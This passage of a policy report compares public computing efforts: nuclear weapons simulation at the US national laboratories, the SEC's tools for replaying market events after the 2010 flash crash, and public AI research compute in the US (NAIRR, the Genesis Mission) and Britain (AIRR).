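| Roadrunner | Los Alamos | IBM | 2008 | 1,000 | Department of Energy |
| El Capitan | Livermore | HPE | 2025 | 1,809,000 | TOP500 |

El Capitan led the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers until June 2026, when LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, China, overtook it. LineShine kept first place in November with 2.198 million teraflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

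Hardware was a fairly small part of the cost. ASCI spent more than $5.2 billion in its first decade, and Larzelere reports that over 80% of that money supported people doing research. Schwitters and colleagues put the large computers at about 15% of the budget.

### How a simulation earns trust

A simulation can match an old test for the wrong reasons. Before ASCI, designers often adjusted their models with "fudge" factors until the results agreed with particular experiments. Such a model might describe the tested weapon well but be wrong about the same weapon forty years later. ASCI's developers tried to rely on basic physics instead, and they test their software in several ways.

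They start by checking that the program solves its equations correctly, which they call verification. They give it a problem with a known exact answer, such as an expanding spherical shock wave, and compare its result with that answer. They can also refine the grid and see whether the error shrinks as fast as the mathematics predicts.

Verification can't show that the equations describe the real world, so the developers also do what they call validation, which means comparing simulations with physical experiments. In one simple test, they fire a metal cylinder at a rigid plate and compare its final shape with the one the program predicted. They keep the model's settings fixed across a collection of experiments so that they can't tune them to fit each one.

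Records of past nuclear tests are the most valuable data for validation, because no other data cover complete nuclear explosions. Schwitters and colleagues describe an effort to explain many old tests with one consistent model, and to reduce and eventually eliminate special adjustments for individual tests. This takes an enormous amount of computing, because researchers may have to simulate hundreds of tests many times each. The Department of Energy reports that the work has also exposed misunderstandings in the historical record.

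Researchers then estimate how wrong a result could be, given imperfect data and the model's approximations. One way is to repeat a simulation with different inputs, much as weather services run ensembles. El Capitan is fast enough to do this routinely in three dimensions. Researchers can accept more uncertainty when a weapon has a wider design margin, which is the gap between the conditions it must survive and those in which it would fail.

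Some of the missing data can come only from new experiments, in which the laboratories set off explosives around plutonium in amounts or shapes that cannot sustain a chain reaction. They plan two new instruments, one to take X-ray images of the plutonium and one to measure the rate of the nuclear reactions. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) puts the cost of both, including upgrades to the underground site, at $2.5 billion to $2.6 billion, more than four times the price of El Capitan.

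Los Alamos and Livermore have each written their own simulation software, with several competing teams, and programme officials told GAO that this helped the laboratories validate one another's work. This helps guard against programming mistakes and unexamined habits, but it is less effective against errors the laboratories share, because both draw on the same test archive and much of the same physics.

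Predictions are more convincing when they are made before anyone has the answer. Engineers at Sandia had to fit the B61-12 bomb to the F-35 fighter before the aircraft was available, so they simulated the conditions inside its bomb bay. Later flight tests showed that the simulations were accurate. This was a mechanical problem that engineers could test directly, but nobody can test a simulation of the nuclear explosion that way while the moratorium lasts.

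### Criticism from auditors and physicists

GAO's 1999 audit found that the estimated cost of ASCI for fiscal years 1996 to 2001 had risen from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion, and that the department often couldn't tell whether the programme was on schedule. Los Alamos officials had never heard of one important milestone, on ageing at microscopic scale, that had been due in 1997. Sandia officials believed they had met it but couldn't say exactly what it had required. A major software project at Sandia was six months late, although its paperwork showed that it had met most of its milestones.

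The auditors also found that publicity about the hardware was misleading. The department had announced a world speed record for the Los Alamos machine based on an easier test than the one in the contract. On the contract's test, the machine would have been half as fast.

The department accepted that it needed better oversight and promised detailed milestones and quarterly progress checks. Classifying ASCI as a "strategic system" would have brought closer supervision from senior officials, but the department refused because it thought this would duplicate existing reviews. It also rejected new procedures for tracking costs, saying that its existing systems were adequate and that it needed flexibility in a fast-changing industry. GAO replied that those systems couldn't show which projects were over budget. The department's wish for flexibility was reasonable, since a decade of work on unproven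 computers couldn't have been planned in detail, but it doesn't explain why the program had milestones that nobody could define.

Auditors also questioned whether the laboratories needed so much computing power. The department spent about $826 million on supercomputers between 1994 and 1997, yet its laboratories used only about 59% of the capacity, according to GAO's *Department of Energy*. By 2003, however, Schwitters and colleagues found that demand for ASCI's machines was twice what they could supply. They worried more about total capacity than about the speed of the largest machine, and recommended buying additional machines for ordinary jobs. They also suggested reviewing Cold War requirements about the conditions a weapon might meet on its way to a target, because some required a lot of computing time to simulate scenarios that might no longer be realistic.

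More recently, GAO's *High-Performance Computing* criticised the purchase of El Capitan because the contractor in charge of the acquisition had compared the alternatives itself. The department's policies required an independent comparison.

Whether simulation can replace testing is a harder question. Schwitters and colleagues judged ASCI's computers "absolutely essential" to stewardship but wrote that the computers and software did not yet fully meet the programme's objectives. The simulations needed finer grids to capture important processes at very small scales, and scientists still didn't understand turbulence and the mixing of materials well enough. Faster computers make finer grids possible but help less with the poorly understood physics. The group called better science the most cost-effective way to reduce risk.

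Some critics doubted that JASON was the right judge. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, a review for the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs, Mello (1995) objected that many JASON members, including Sidney Drell, had close ties to the Energy Department. He was discussing an earlier study of stewardship, for which the department had not asked JASON to weigh the costs of projects against their benefits. Drell also contributed to the 2003 review, which was openly critical of the software, but the weapons agency had set its questions too.

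The department responds mainly by pointing to the record since 1992. It says that simulations have been vital in avoiding a return to underground testing, and that some weapons have stayed in service for more than 40 years. According to GAO, the moratorium still depends on officials judging that the country doesn't need explosive tests. This is reasonable evidence that experts trust the methods, but it can't confirm that the weapons would work, because nobody has set one off since 1992.

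The case for simulation is strongest when a weapon is close to a design the country once tested. The further a design departs from the tested ones, the less useful the test archive is for finding errors in its simulation. Weapons close to tested designs may become less common. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) lists work on two warheads under development, the W87-1 and the W93, among El Capitan's jobs, and the Department of Energy expects "fundamentally modified or new weapons" to enter the stockpile.

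### An unusually powerful customer

The government had an advantage that few regulators have, because it owned what it was modelling. Its laboratories had designed the weapons, held the test records and could take a warhead apart whenever they needed to. No company could refuse them access or claim the design was a trade secret.

One department also set the goal, paid for the machines and used the results, so it could give manufacturers a specific target and keep buying for long enough to make their investment worthwhile. The programme has now lasted three decades. Secrecy protected the designs but limited outside scrutiny. El Capitan handles classified work, while a smaller sister machine, Tuolumne, is used for unclassified research. Most independent scientists cannot examine the most important simulations, so the public has to rely on auditors and on advisers with security clearance.

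The government also had influence over manufacturers because in the 1990s it was the largest customer for the fastest computers. A contract worth tens of millions of dollars could change what Intel or IBM built. The Energy Department is now buying machines for AI as well, but it has become a much smaller customer than the companies whose technology it wants to use. Its El Capitan supercomputer cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware in xAI's Colossus.

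## Stock markets: a regulator that could not replay a crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, was in a much weaker position than the weapons laboratories because it did not own the markets it had to explain, and private firms had most of the records and better tools for analysing them. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, took almost five months to explain what soon became known as the flash crash.

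### Half an hour of trading

The crash started in trading of the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders use it to bet on the whole market, or to insure against a fall, without buying or selling 500 different shares. At 2:32 p.m., with markets already under strain, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings.

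The company left the selling to a computer program. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The rule treated high volume as a sign that many people wanted to buy. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume doubled, it would sell 18,000, even though there were no new buyers who wanted to keep them.

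High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and accumulated about 3,300. They then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts. Over the same period they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, more than a third of the total, because they were mostly trading with each other. The fund's program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

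By then the fall had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had paused because prices were moving so far, which left few serious offers to buy or sell. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier, according to the regulators' executive summary, reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Some shares sold for a cent. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before recovering to end the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *Summary of the SEC-CFTC report* (2010).

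### Why the explanation took until September

The two agencies published preliminary findings on 18 May and their main report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Charles Collver, an SEC economist, later said the work caused "a lot of headaches because it was difficult to get the data". He described many weeks of finding data and reconstructing events, and dozens of economists, lawyers, consultants and analysts from both agencies took part at some point (Markets Media).

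The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a consultation paper, describes the scattered records its staff had to work with. For decades they had sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper, and since the late 1980s they had sent the same requests electronically, still under the name "blue sheets". The brokers' self-regulatory body kept an audit trail of orders, OATS, but didn't extend it to all exchange-listed shares until 2011. Options exchanges had a separate trail, and individual exchanges kept their own. A different regulator oversaw futures.

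Staff then had to put the records in order, but each exchange and broker had stamped events with its own clock. FOW's figures imply that about 2,300 E-Minis were trading every second at the height of the selling. At that rate, if the futures exchange's clock differed from a stock exchange's by 50 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), an investigator couldn't tell whether more than 100 of those contracts traded before or after a given share sale, which makes it hard to establish which market was leading the other down.

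The hardest job was rebuilding the order books. An order book is the list of offers waiting at each price. To recreate one, a computer starts with the book at some known moment and applies every later order, change, cancellation and trade in sequence. If one cancellation is missing, the rebuilt book shows a withdrawn offer for the rest of the replay. High-frequency firms kept such books up to date for every share they traded because their business depended on it. Even months after the crash, the SEC had no system that could rebuild the books for the whole market.

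A list of completed trades is no substitute, because it leaves out cancelled orders. In 2015 American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-Mini market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed, but the 2010 report did not mention this kind of manipulation.

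### MIDAS: renting the traders' own tools

The SEC's quicker remedy was to rent technology that traders already had. In 2013 it began using the Market Information Data Analytics System, or MIDAS, which runs in the cloud. FinTech Futures' *SEC hopes for Midas touch from HFT surveillance system* reports that MIDAS was based on high-frequency trading software from a firm called Tradeworx. This was a sensible shortcut because a high-frequency firm has to take in every exchange's messages and keep thousands of order books current, and the SEC needed much the same software to study past trading.

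MIDAS collects about a billion records a day from the data feeds of 13 stock exchanges, each timed to the microsecond (a millionth of a second), according to the SEC's *MIDAS*. It also collects data on options and futures. Staff can analyse thousands of shares over six months or a year, which can mean processing 100 billion records at once. Federal News Network reports that searching a billion trading records used to take the agency weeks or months.

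The exchanges were already selling these feeds to traders, so the SEC could subscribe like any other customer, without new legal powers. Renting also made it fairly easy to change suppliers. When MayStreet took over the data supply in November 2019, the SEC at first kept its existing cloud storage and the software its staff used, according to A-Team Insight.

SEC staff have used MIDAS mainly to study how markets work. They publish their findings in a series called Data Highlights and in longer white papers. They also release charts and dozens of datasets on the SEC's market structure page, so the SEC gets help from academics it doesn't employ. WRDS, a data service at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, offers researchers free MIDAS measures for more than 8,000 securities. One is the cancel-to-trade ratio, the number of orders canceled for each one that results in a trade, which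 is a rough indicator of high-frequency activity.

But the feeds are anonymous, so MIDAS can show thousands of orders appearing and vanishing within a second without showing whether one firm or many sent them. An investigator who suspects manipulation needs to know who placed the orders, and more computing power can't recover identities that the feeds don't contain.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

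On 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a rule requiring a fuller record, which it adopted in July 2012 as Rule 613. The rule ordered the stock and options exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that polices brokers, to build a single database of every order, called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The exchanges and FINRA own and govern the CAT through a company, CAT LLC, and a FINRA subsidiary operates it.

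The database is meant to follow each order from beginning to end. Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares, and the broker sends 600 of the order to one exchange and 400 to another. The process runs as follows:

1. The broker reports receiving the customer's order, then reports sending out each of the two parts.
2. Each exchange reports the arrival of its part and what became of it, whether a trade, a change or a cancellation.
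3. The system matches the broker's record of sending with the exchange's record of receiving, using details that appear in both, such as an order number.
4. It joins the matched records into one chain that leads from the customer's instruction to every resulting trade.

The SEC calls the shared details "key fields". Its older data sources often lacked them or recorded them too coarsely, so staff had to link events by hand and made mistakes. Linking events also depends on accurate clocks, because a record stamped to the microsecond is still wrong by 50,000 microseconds if the clock is off by 50 milliseconds. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), a rule the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time and check them before the market opens and during the day.

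Building the CAT took far longer than renting MIDAS. The exchanges did not get a plan approved until 2016. Brokers began reporting in phases from 2020, FINRA switched off OATS in September 2021, and the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, twelve years after the SEC ordered it.

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, about 4.4 times as much. At that rate, the CAT costs as much as the El Capitan supercomputer roughly every two and a half years. The SEC attributes part of the increase to busier markets, since more messages need more storage and processing. The 2016 plan allowed for 58 billion records a day, and actual volumes have been well above that. Longer trading hours, which several exchanges want, could raise them further.

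| | MIDAS | Consolidated Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| In use | from 2013 | ordered in 2012, complete in 2024 |
| Records a day | about 1 billion | more than 58 billion |
| Source of the data | feeds that exchanges sell | compulsory reports from exchanges and brokers |
| Shows which customer traded | no | only by a code |
| Covers futures | yes | no |

The CAT is the only source that gives American regulators order-level records across the whole stock market. SEC staff used it for their 2021 report on GameStop, a video-game retailer whose share price soared that January as small investors rushed in. It let them count the accounts trading the stock, which they couldn't have done with MIDAS. But the CAT covers only shares and options, and the 2010 crash began in futures. To replay that crash and identify the traders, the SEC would still have to combine its own records with the CFTC's.

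### Machines, data and analysts

The two systems fixed different weaknesses. In 2010 the SEC lacked the hardware and software to replay a market, and it fixed this in under three years by hiring a supplier. It also lacked a complete record to replay. No supplier could sell it one, because brokers and exchanges had not been recording some of the events, and only a legal obligation could make them start doing so in a common format.

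The SEC had always had the right to ask firms for records. In the months after the crash, a standing duty on firms to report would have been more useful, because staff had to know what to ask for, wait for the answers, and then combine incompatible files. Regulators that can legally request access to AI models, such as the European AI Office, may face the same problems.

Both systems still need analysts to decide which of a billion records matter and to notice when an odd pattern comes from a faulty clock rather than fraud. The SEC can share this work with outsiders by publishing MIDAS data, but it can't publish the CAT's records, which are confidential.

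### Objections to a complete record

The most basic objection is that the government shouldn't keep such a database at all. In a statement quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*, Hester Peirce, then an SEC commissioner, defended people's right to take part in the market "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing". *Victory for liberty*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, calls the CAT one of the most intrusive surveillance programmes in finance.

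The SEC has responded largely by removing personal data. In 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of American individuals, and in January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete what they already held. This addresses much of the privacy objection, but an investigator who finds a suspicious pattern in the CAT now has to ask the brokers who was behind it, often through the blue sheets that the CAT was supposed to improve on.

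Security is a related worry. Chris Iacovella, who leads the American Securities Association, a trade group for financial firms, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). In July 2026, while the SEC's inspector general was investigating leaked case files, his group argued that the leak proved the danger of holding personal data (Randall 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC*). The files were the SEC's own and not part of the CAT, so the leak is weak evidence of how well CAT LLC protects its database. It is more relevant to whether the SEC should hold the data itself. The SEC had earlier proposed stricter security rules for people who use CAT data, but it withdrew them (Lofchie, *SEC Withdraws 14 Rulemaking Proposals*).

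Critics of the cost mostly blame the way the exchanges run the system. SIFMA, the main trade association for brokers and investment banks, attributes the overruns to flawed governance and "insular decision making" in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. Higher trading volume is another possible explanation, and the two are hard to separate. At the cost per record the SEC estimated in 2016, volume would have had to reach 4.4 times the forecast to account for the whole increase.

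In 2025 the exchanges suggested saving money by leaving out the quotes of options market makers, firms that constantly offer to buy and sell (Sidley, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). That would shrink the database but leave a gap in a record meant to be complete. In December CAT LLC proposed broader cuts that would save $55 million to $73 million a year (Katten). Even with the larger saving, the system would cost about three times the 2016 estimate.

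### The fight over who pays

In 2023 the SEC approved a formula for sharing the CAT's cost between exchanges and brokers. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged it in court, arguing among other things that the CAT itself was unlawful. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) argues similarly that Congress never authorised the CAT, so the fees that paid for it were in effect a tax no legislature had passed.

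On 25 July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the formula on narrower grounds. The court objected that the exchanges could pass their entire share on to brokers while keeping control of the system, so they could decide how much to spend without having to pay for it. The National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025) reports that the court also faulted the SEC for relying on an outdated economic analysis. The judges left the database in place and suspended their decision for 60 days. Brokers continued to receive bills during that time, as CAT LLC's *CAT Alert 2025 03* (2025) had told them they would.

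By May 2026 the dispute was back in the same court, where the two challengers were contesting a later SEC order on the CAT. SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported their request to put that order on hold. Twelve members of Congress, led by Senator Tom Cotton, also supported the request and backed the challenge (Cotton (2026), *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress*).

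Meanwhile the SEC was reconsidering the CAT, whose cost its chairman, Paul Atkins, had said had "ballooned beyond belief". In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether to abolish the CAT, replace it, or own and run it directly, as Katten describes. On 20 November it proposed to run the CAT itself. It would repeal Rule 613, take over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it, and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting much the same data, but to the SEC or a contractor of its choice.

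SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel and three exchange operators had all supported having Congress fund the CAT, according to Legis1. Their agreement is weak evidence for the plan, since most of them would stop paying for the system and taxpayers would start. But the plan addresses the court's main complaint, because the body that controls the spending would have to pay for it from its own budget. It would also make the CAT depend on Congress's annual funding decisions, so a regulator could be legally entitled to data on every order without having enough money to process it.

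The SEC would need staff to manage the system as well as money to run it. In August, Atkins said the agency would assess whether it had the resources to take over (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). Peirce left in October, and the SEC now has only two commissioners (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026*). The public can comment on the plan until 25 January 2027, and the SEC has not said when it will decide.

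## Public supercomputers for AI research in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments have paid for large computers used mainly by university scientists and, in Britain, start-ups. These machines are an obvious place to look for compute to test AI, but their operators have to divide a limited number of hours among hundreds of projects, and they designed their rules for research.

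### The supercomputer centres of 1985

By the early 1980s, the weapons laboratories and weather services had supercomputers, but few American university scientists could get time on one. Some flew to Europe to use American-built machines. In 1982 a panel led by the mathematician Peter Lax described the problem in a report sponsored by the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research. The Lax report recommended wider access to the fastest computers over high-speed networks, more research on software and mathematical methods, training for users, and work on new computer designs.

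In 1985 NSF founded centres at Cornell, in Illinois, near Princeton and in San Diego, and it added one in Pittsburgh a year later. Scientists applied for time, reviewers ranked the applications on merit, and successful applicants paid nothing. NSF linked the centres with a network, NSFNET, so that scientists could use them from their own universities, and this network became the backbone of the early internet. Programmers at the Illinois centre later wrote Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular in 1993. The Princeton centre closed after about five years, once the company that made its computers had shut down.

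Nobody planned the browser, so it is poor evidence of what the next public supercomputer will produce. But the centres did relieve the computing shortage they were meant to address, and NSF could afford them because a leading supercomputer then cost tens of millions of dollars at most. The hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion, which would use up most of NSF's current annual budget of roughly $9 billion.

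### NAIRR: a $2.6 billion plan and a donated pilot

When AI research outgrew university budgets, Congress asked for a plan much like Lax's. A federal task force delivered it in January 2023, proposing the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. Most of the money would have bought computing and data in three rounds, and the rest would mainly have paid for an organisation to run the service:

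3 rounds × $750 million = $2.25 billion

6 years × about $60 million = $0.36 billion

Congress did not provide the money, but NSF opened a pilot in January 2024 using time on existing federal supercomputers and contributions from companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and other support, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Nagar and Eaves judged that the pilot's roughly 5,000 H100 chips were probably too few for the country's researchers.

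The pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the number of research teams and educators at about 900 over two and a half years, spread across all 50 states. If all 900 shared 5,000 chips equally, each would have five or six, which is enough to fine-tune a model of moderate size or run a modest set of tests, but far too few to train a large model.

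The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. On 1 September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre that will make the programme permanent. The San Diego Supercomputer Center, one of the original centres from 1985, leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will run a single national portal for applications, coordinate the companies and agencies that supply computing, and train and support users.

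The award is $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The task force thought the organisation running NAIRR would need $55 million to $65 million a year, so the centre has about an eighth of the planned running budget. The award pays for coordination and support, and includes nothing comparable to the $2.25 billion planned for buying resources. In August, NSF announced another $100 million for state and regional AI computing hubs, which the operations centre will work with. Together, the two sums equal about 5% of the budget in the 2023 plan.

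That percentage somewhat overstates the gap because it leaves out donations and the federal machines that NAIRR users share, including a large new NSF computing facility that the Texas centre leads. But NAIRR does not control most of these resources. A company can stop giving credits when a pledge runs out, and an agency can keep more of its machine for its own work.

Dependence on donors is also awkward for research that examines the donors' products. Government Executive lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners. Even if a company doesn't interfere, a researcher who relies on its credits may choose a less sensitive topic. There is no public evidence that this has happened in NAIRR. Public money also carries a similar risk. From April 2025 NSF cancelled many research grants that the administration considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion, and Government Executive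 reports that some of them dealt with detecting deepfakes.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest current American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy, which already owned the country's best public supercomputers, runs the programme. Trump ordered the department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform to speed up research.

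The department had announced several new AI machines a month earlier. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, Nvidia and Oracle were to build Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) were to build Lux and then Discovery, under a partnership worth about $1 billion in public and private money.

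The terms differ from those for El Capitan, which the government bought. For the AMD machines, a department official told Reuters that the companies would supply the computers and the capital, the department would host them, and both sides would share the computing power. This arrangement can give the government a bigger machine than it could afford on its own. But if a company uses some of the 100,000 chips in a national laboratory, fewer are available for public use. The value of such a deal to the public depends on how the partners divide the hours and who has priority when both want the machine at once.

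In July 2026 the department named the first 278 projects that the mission would fund. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments on the same occasion. Kratsios described these as commitments to expand the whole mission, which covers data, automated laboratories and quantum computers as well as chips. The sum is therefore not the budget of the 278 projects or a budget for chips alone.

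Companies also contribute. Microsoft offered $60 million, made up of $40 million in cloud and AI credits for researchers over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support. That is about 1% of the federal figure of $5 billion, and Burt calls it "a mere drop in the bucket". The companies' larger contribution is probably the capital they put into shared machines, which neither figure reflects.

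By July the mission's consortium had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities. Its list of scientific problems includes the causes of chronic disease, the power grid, early detection of biological threats and faster design of weapons. Some of this work could help a government judge the risks of AI, particularly in biology, but the mission's purpose is to use AI for science.

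### Britain cancels and starts again

In March 2023, Britain's *Future of compute review* recommended an AI Research Resource (AIRR) for British researchers, beginning with at least 3,000 top-grade AI chips. The Conservative government went further. By November it had announced two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and the smaller Dawn at Cambridge, and it soon promised another £500 million for AIRR. It also planned an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh for science in general.

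In August 2024 the new Labour government cancelled both the £500 million and the £800 million, saying that its predecessor had never set the money aside. The two parties argued for a long time about whether funding for Edinburgh had existed (Salmon 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). Isambard-AI and Dawn survived because they already had their funding.

Within a year Labour had revived most of the plan. In January 2025 it promised to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, and in June it committed up to £750 million to the Edinburgh machine. In July the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), which allotted more than £1 billion to AIRR and warned that most of the country's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. A year's delay is harmful in these conditions because a supercomputer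 takes several years to plan, buy and install.

Isambard-AI shows that a public supercomputer can be built faster. It cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, and opened fully in July 2025, less than two years after ministers announced it. London Economics, which the government hired to evaluate AIRR, called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". It found that 43 universities had used AIRR for 414 projects. About two-fifths of the users it surveyed said that AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services. Users have reason to speak well of free computing, so the number of projects is better evidence than the survey.

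### What twentyfold means

DSIT expresses its target as a rise from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 by 2030. An exaFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP per second. Nagar and Eaves credit NAIRR with 3.77 exaFLOPS, which makes Britain's programme look more than five times as big as America's. Dividing by the number of chips shows otherwise:

3.77 exaFLOPS ÷ 5,000 chips = 0.75 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip (NAIRR)

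21 exaFLOPS ÷ 5,448 chips = 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip (Isambard-AI)

The American and British programmes use similar chips. The British performance figure counts 8-bit arithmetic under ideal conditions, while the American one uses a more demanding standard. The two programmes had about the same number of chips in 2025, although Britain has a fifth of America's population.

If Britain meets its target, its whole public AI capacity in 2030 will be about 109,000 H100-equivalents, or twenty times that of Isambard-AI. That is a little more than half the size of Colossus in 2025. It is also under 1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that the world had by the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents Epoch AI finds*.

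Britain's budget for expanding its public computing power looks tight. The government wants to add the equivalent of about 104,000 H100 chips for something over £1 billion, or roughly $13,000 each, and some of that money will go on renting cloud computing. Colossus's hardware cost about $35,000 per H100-equivalent, so prices would have to fall by nearly two-thirds. This is plausible, since each generation of chips does more for the money, but it gives the government a reason to buy late. DSIT expects yearly spending to rise to more than £300 million in 2029. If much of the capacity arrives near the deadline, researchers and regulators will have little of it in the years before.

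### What Britain had built by late 2026

Progress towards the target was slow at first. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, Isambard-AI had about 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn about 1,024 Intel chips in April 2026. These numbers were the same as in July 2025. Other countries kept building, and between November 2025 and November 2026 Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the TOP500 ranking and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

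The first expansion was in Cambridge. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to increase AIRR's capacity there sixfold by the spring, according to the University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer*. Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer* reports that the money would support a new system called Zenith. Zenith, which uses AMD chips, officially launched in June, according to the University of Cambridge's *DSIT Minister attends launch Cambridge Zenith AI supercomputer*.

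Six times Dawn is less than it may sound. Dawn's chips are somewhat slower than H100s, but suppose that each one counts as a full H100:

1,024 × 6 = 6,144 in Cambridge

6,144 + 5,448 = 11,592 in all

That would roughly double AIRR and take it to about a tenth of the 2030 target. The real figure is probably lower.

DSIT also planned to rent cloud computing for work that doesn't need a single large machine. The change log for the official guidance, *AI Research Resource* (2026), lists a call for users of this service in July 2026. The guidance then still listed only Isambard-AI and Dawn as AIRR's machines, so Zenith may not yet have been open to ordinary applicants.

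Edinburgh's new supercomputer, which was due to start service in early 2027 under the roadmap, is further behind. EPCC, the university centre that will run the machine, reported in *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) that builders had only just completed the building's frame in September 2026. According to its autumn newsletter (EPCC, 2026), the centre was still choosing what to buy and expected to start the service in the first quarter of 2028. The machine will handle both AI and conventional simulation, but it does not count towards AIRR's twentyfold target.

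DSIT told an MP that it held no central record of when the chips in Isambard-AI and Dawn were bought, because the universities and suppliers had ordered parts in phases (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is understandable, but a department that wants to replace its machines regularly will need to know how old they are.

### Start-ups ask for 67 million hours

Britain uses some of AIRR to support companies. Sovereign AI, a £500 million government venture fund, invests in British start-ups and can give each of them up to 1 million GPU hours. It received over 200 applications in its first three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), and the applicants asked for more than 67 million GPU hours in total. The most that Isambard-AI could supply in a year is:

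5,448 chips × 8,760 hours = 47.7 million GPU hours

The start-ups had therefore asked for about 17 months of the entire machine's time, assuming it never stopped for repairs and nobody else used it. At 80% utilisation, their requests would take 21 months. Dawn could add at most 9 million hours a year.

These requests overstate what the companies need, because the computing is free and applicants have no reason to ask for less than they could conceivably use. Some applicants will also be weak candidates. The average request was about 335,000 hours, well below the limit of 1 million, and the applicants did not want to use all the hours within the same three months. Still, if the fund turned down two-thirds of the hours, the rest would fill almost half of Isambard-AI for a year.

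More than 200 British start-ups together asked for slightly less computing power than a leading company might use for one training run of 10^26 FLOP.

Sovereign AI responded in June 2026 by doubling the compute available to its start-ups, without disclosing the amount. London Economics had found that AIRR could meet demand during the period it studied, but warned that new allocations, especially Sovereign AI's, were starting to strain capacity. Unless the extra compute came from Zenith or the cloud, other users had to give up computing time.

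A government forecast of future demand is much harder to use. Salmon reports that the consultancy Technopolis put current demand at 33 billion to 40 billion H100 hours a year and expected 1.1 trillion by 2031. Meeting current demand would take about 4 million H100s running day and night, more than a quarter of the world's AI chips at the start of 2026. Technopolis also estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of current demand. That would be at least 5 billion hours a year, but Isambard-AI and Dawn together can supply only 57 million, and other national machines can't plausibly make up the difference. Demand is clearly growing, but the forecast can't be used to work out how many chips Britain should buy.

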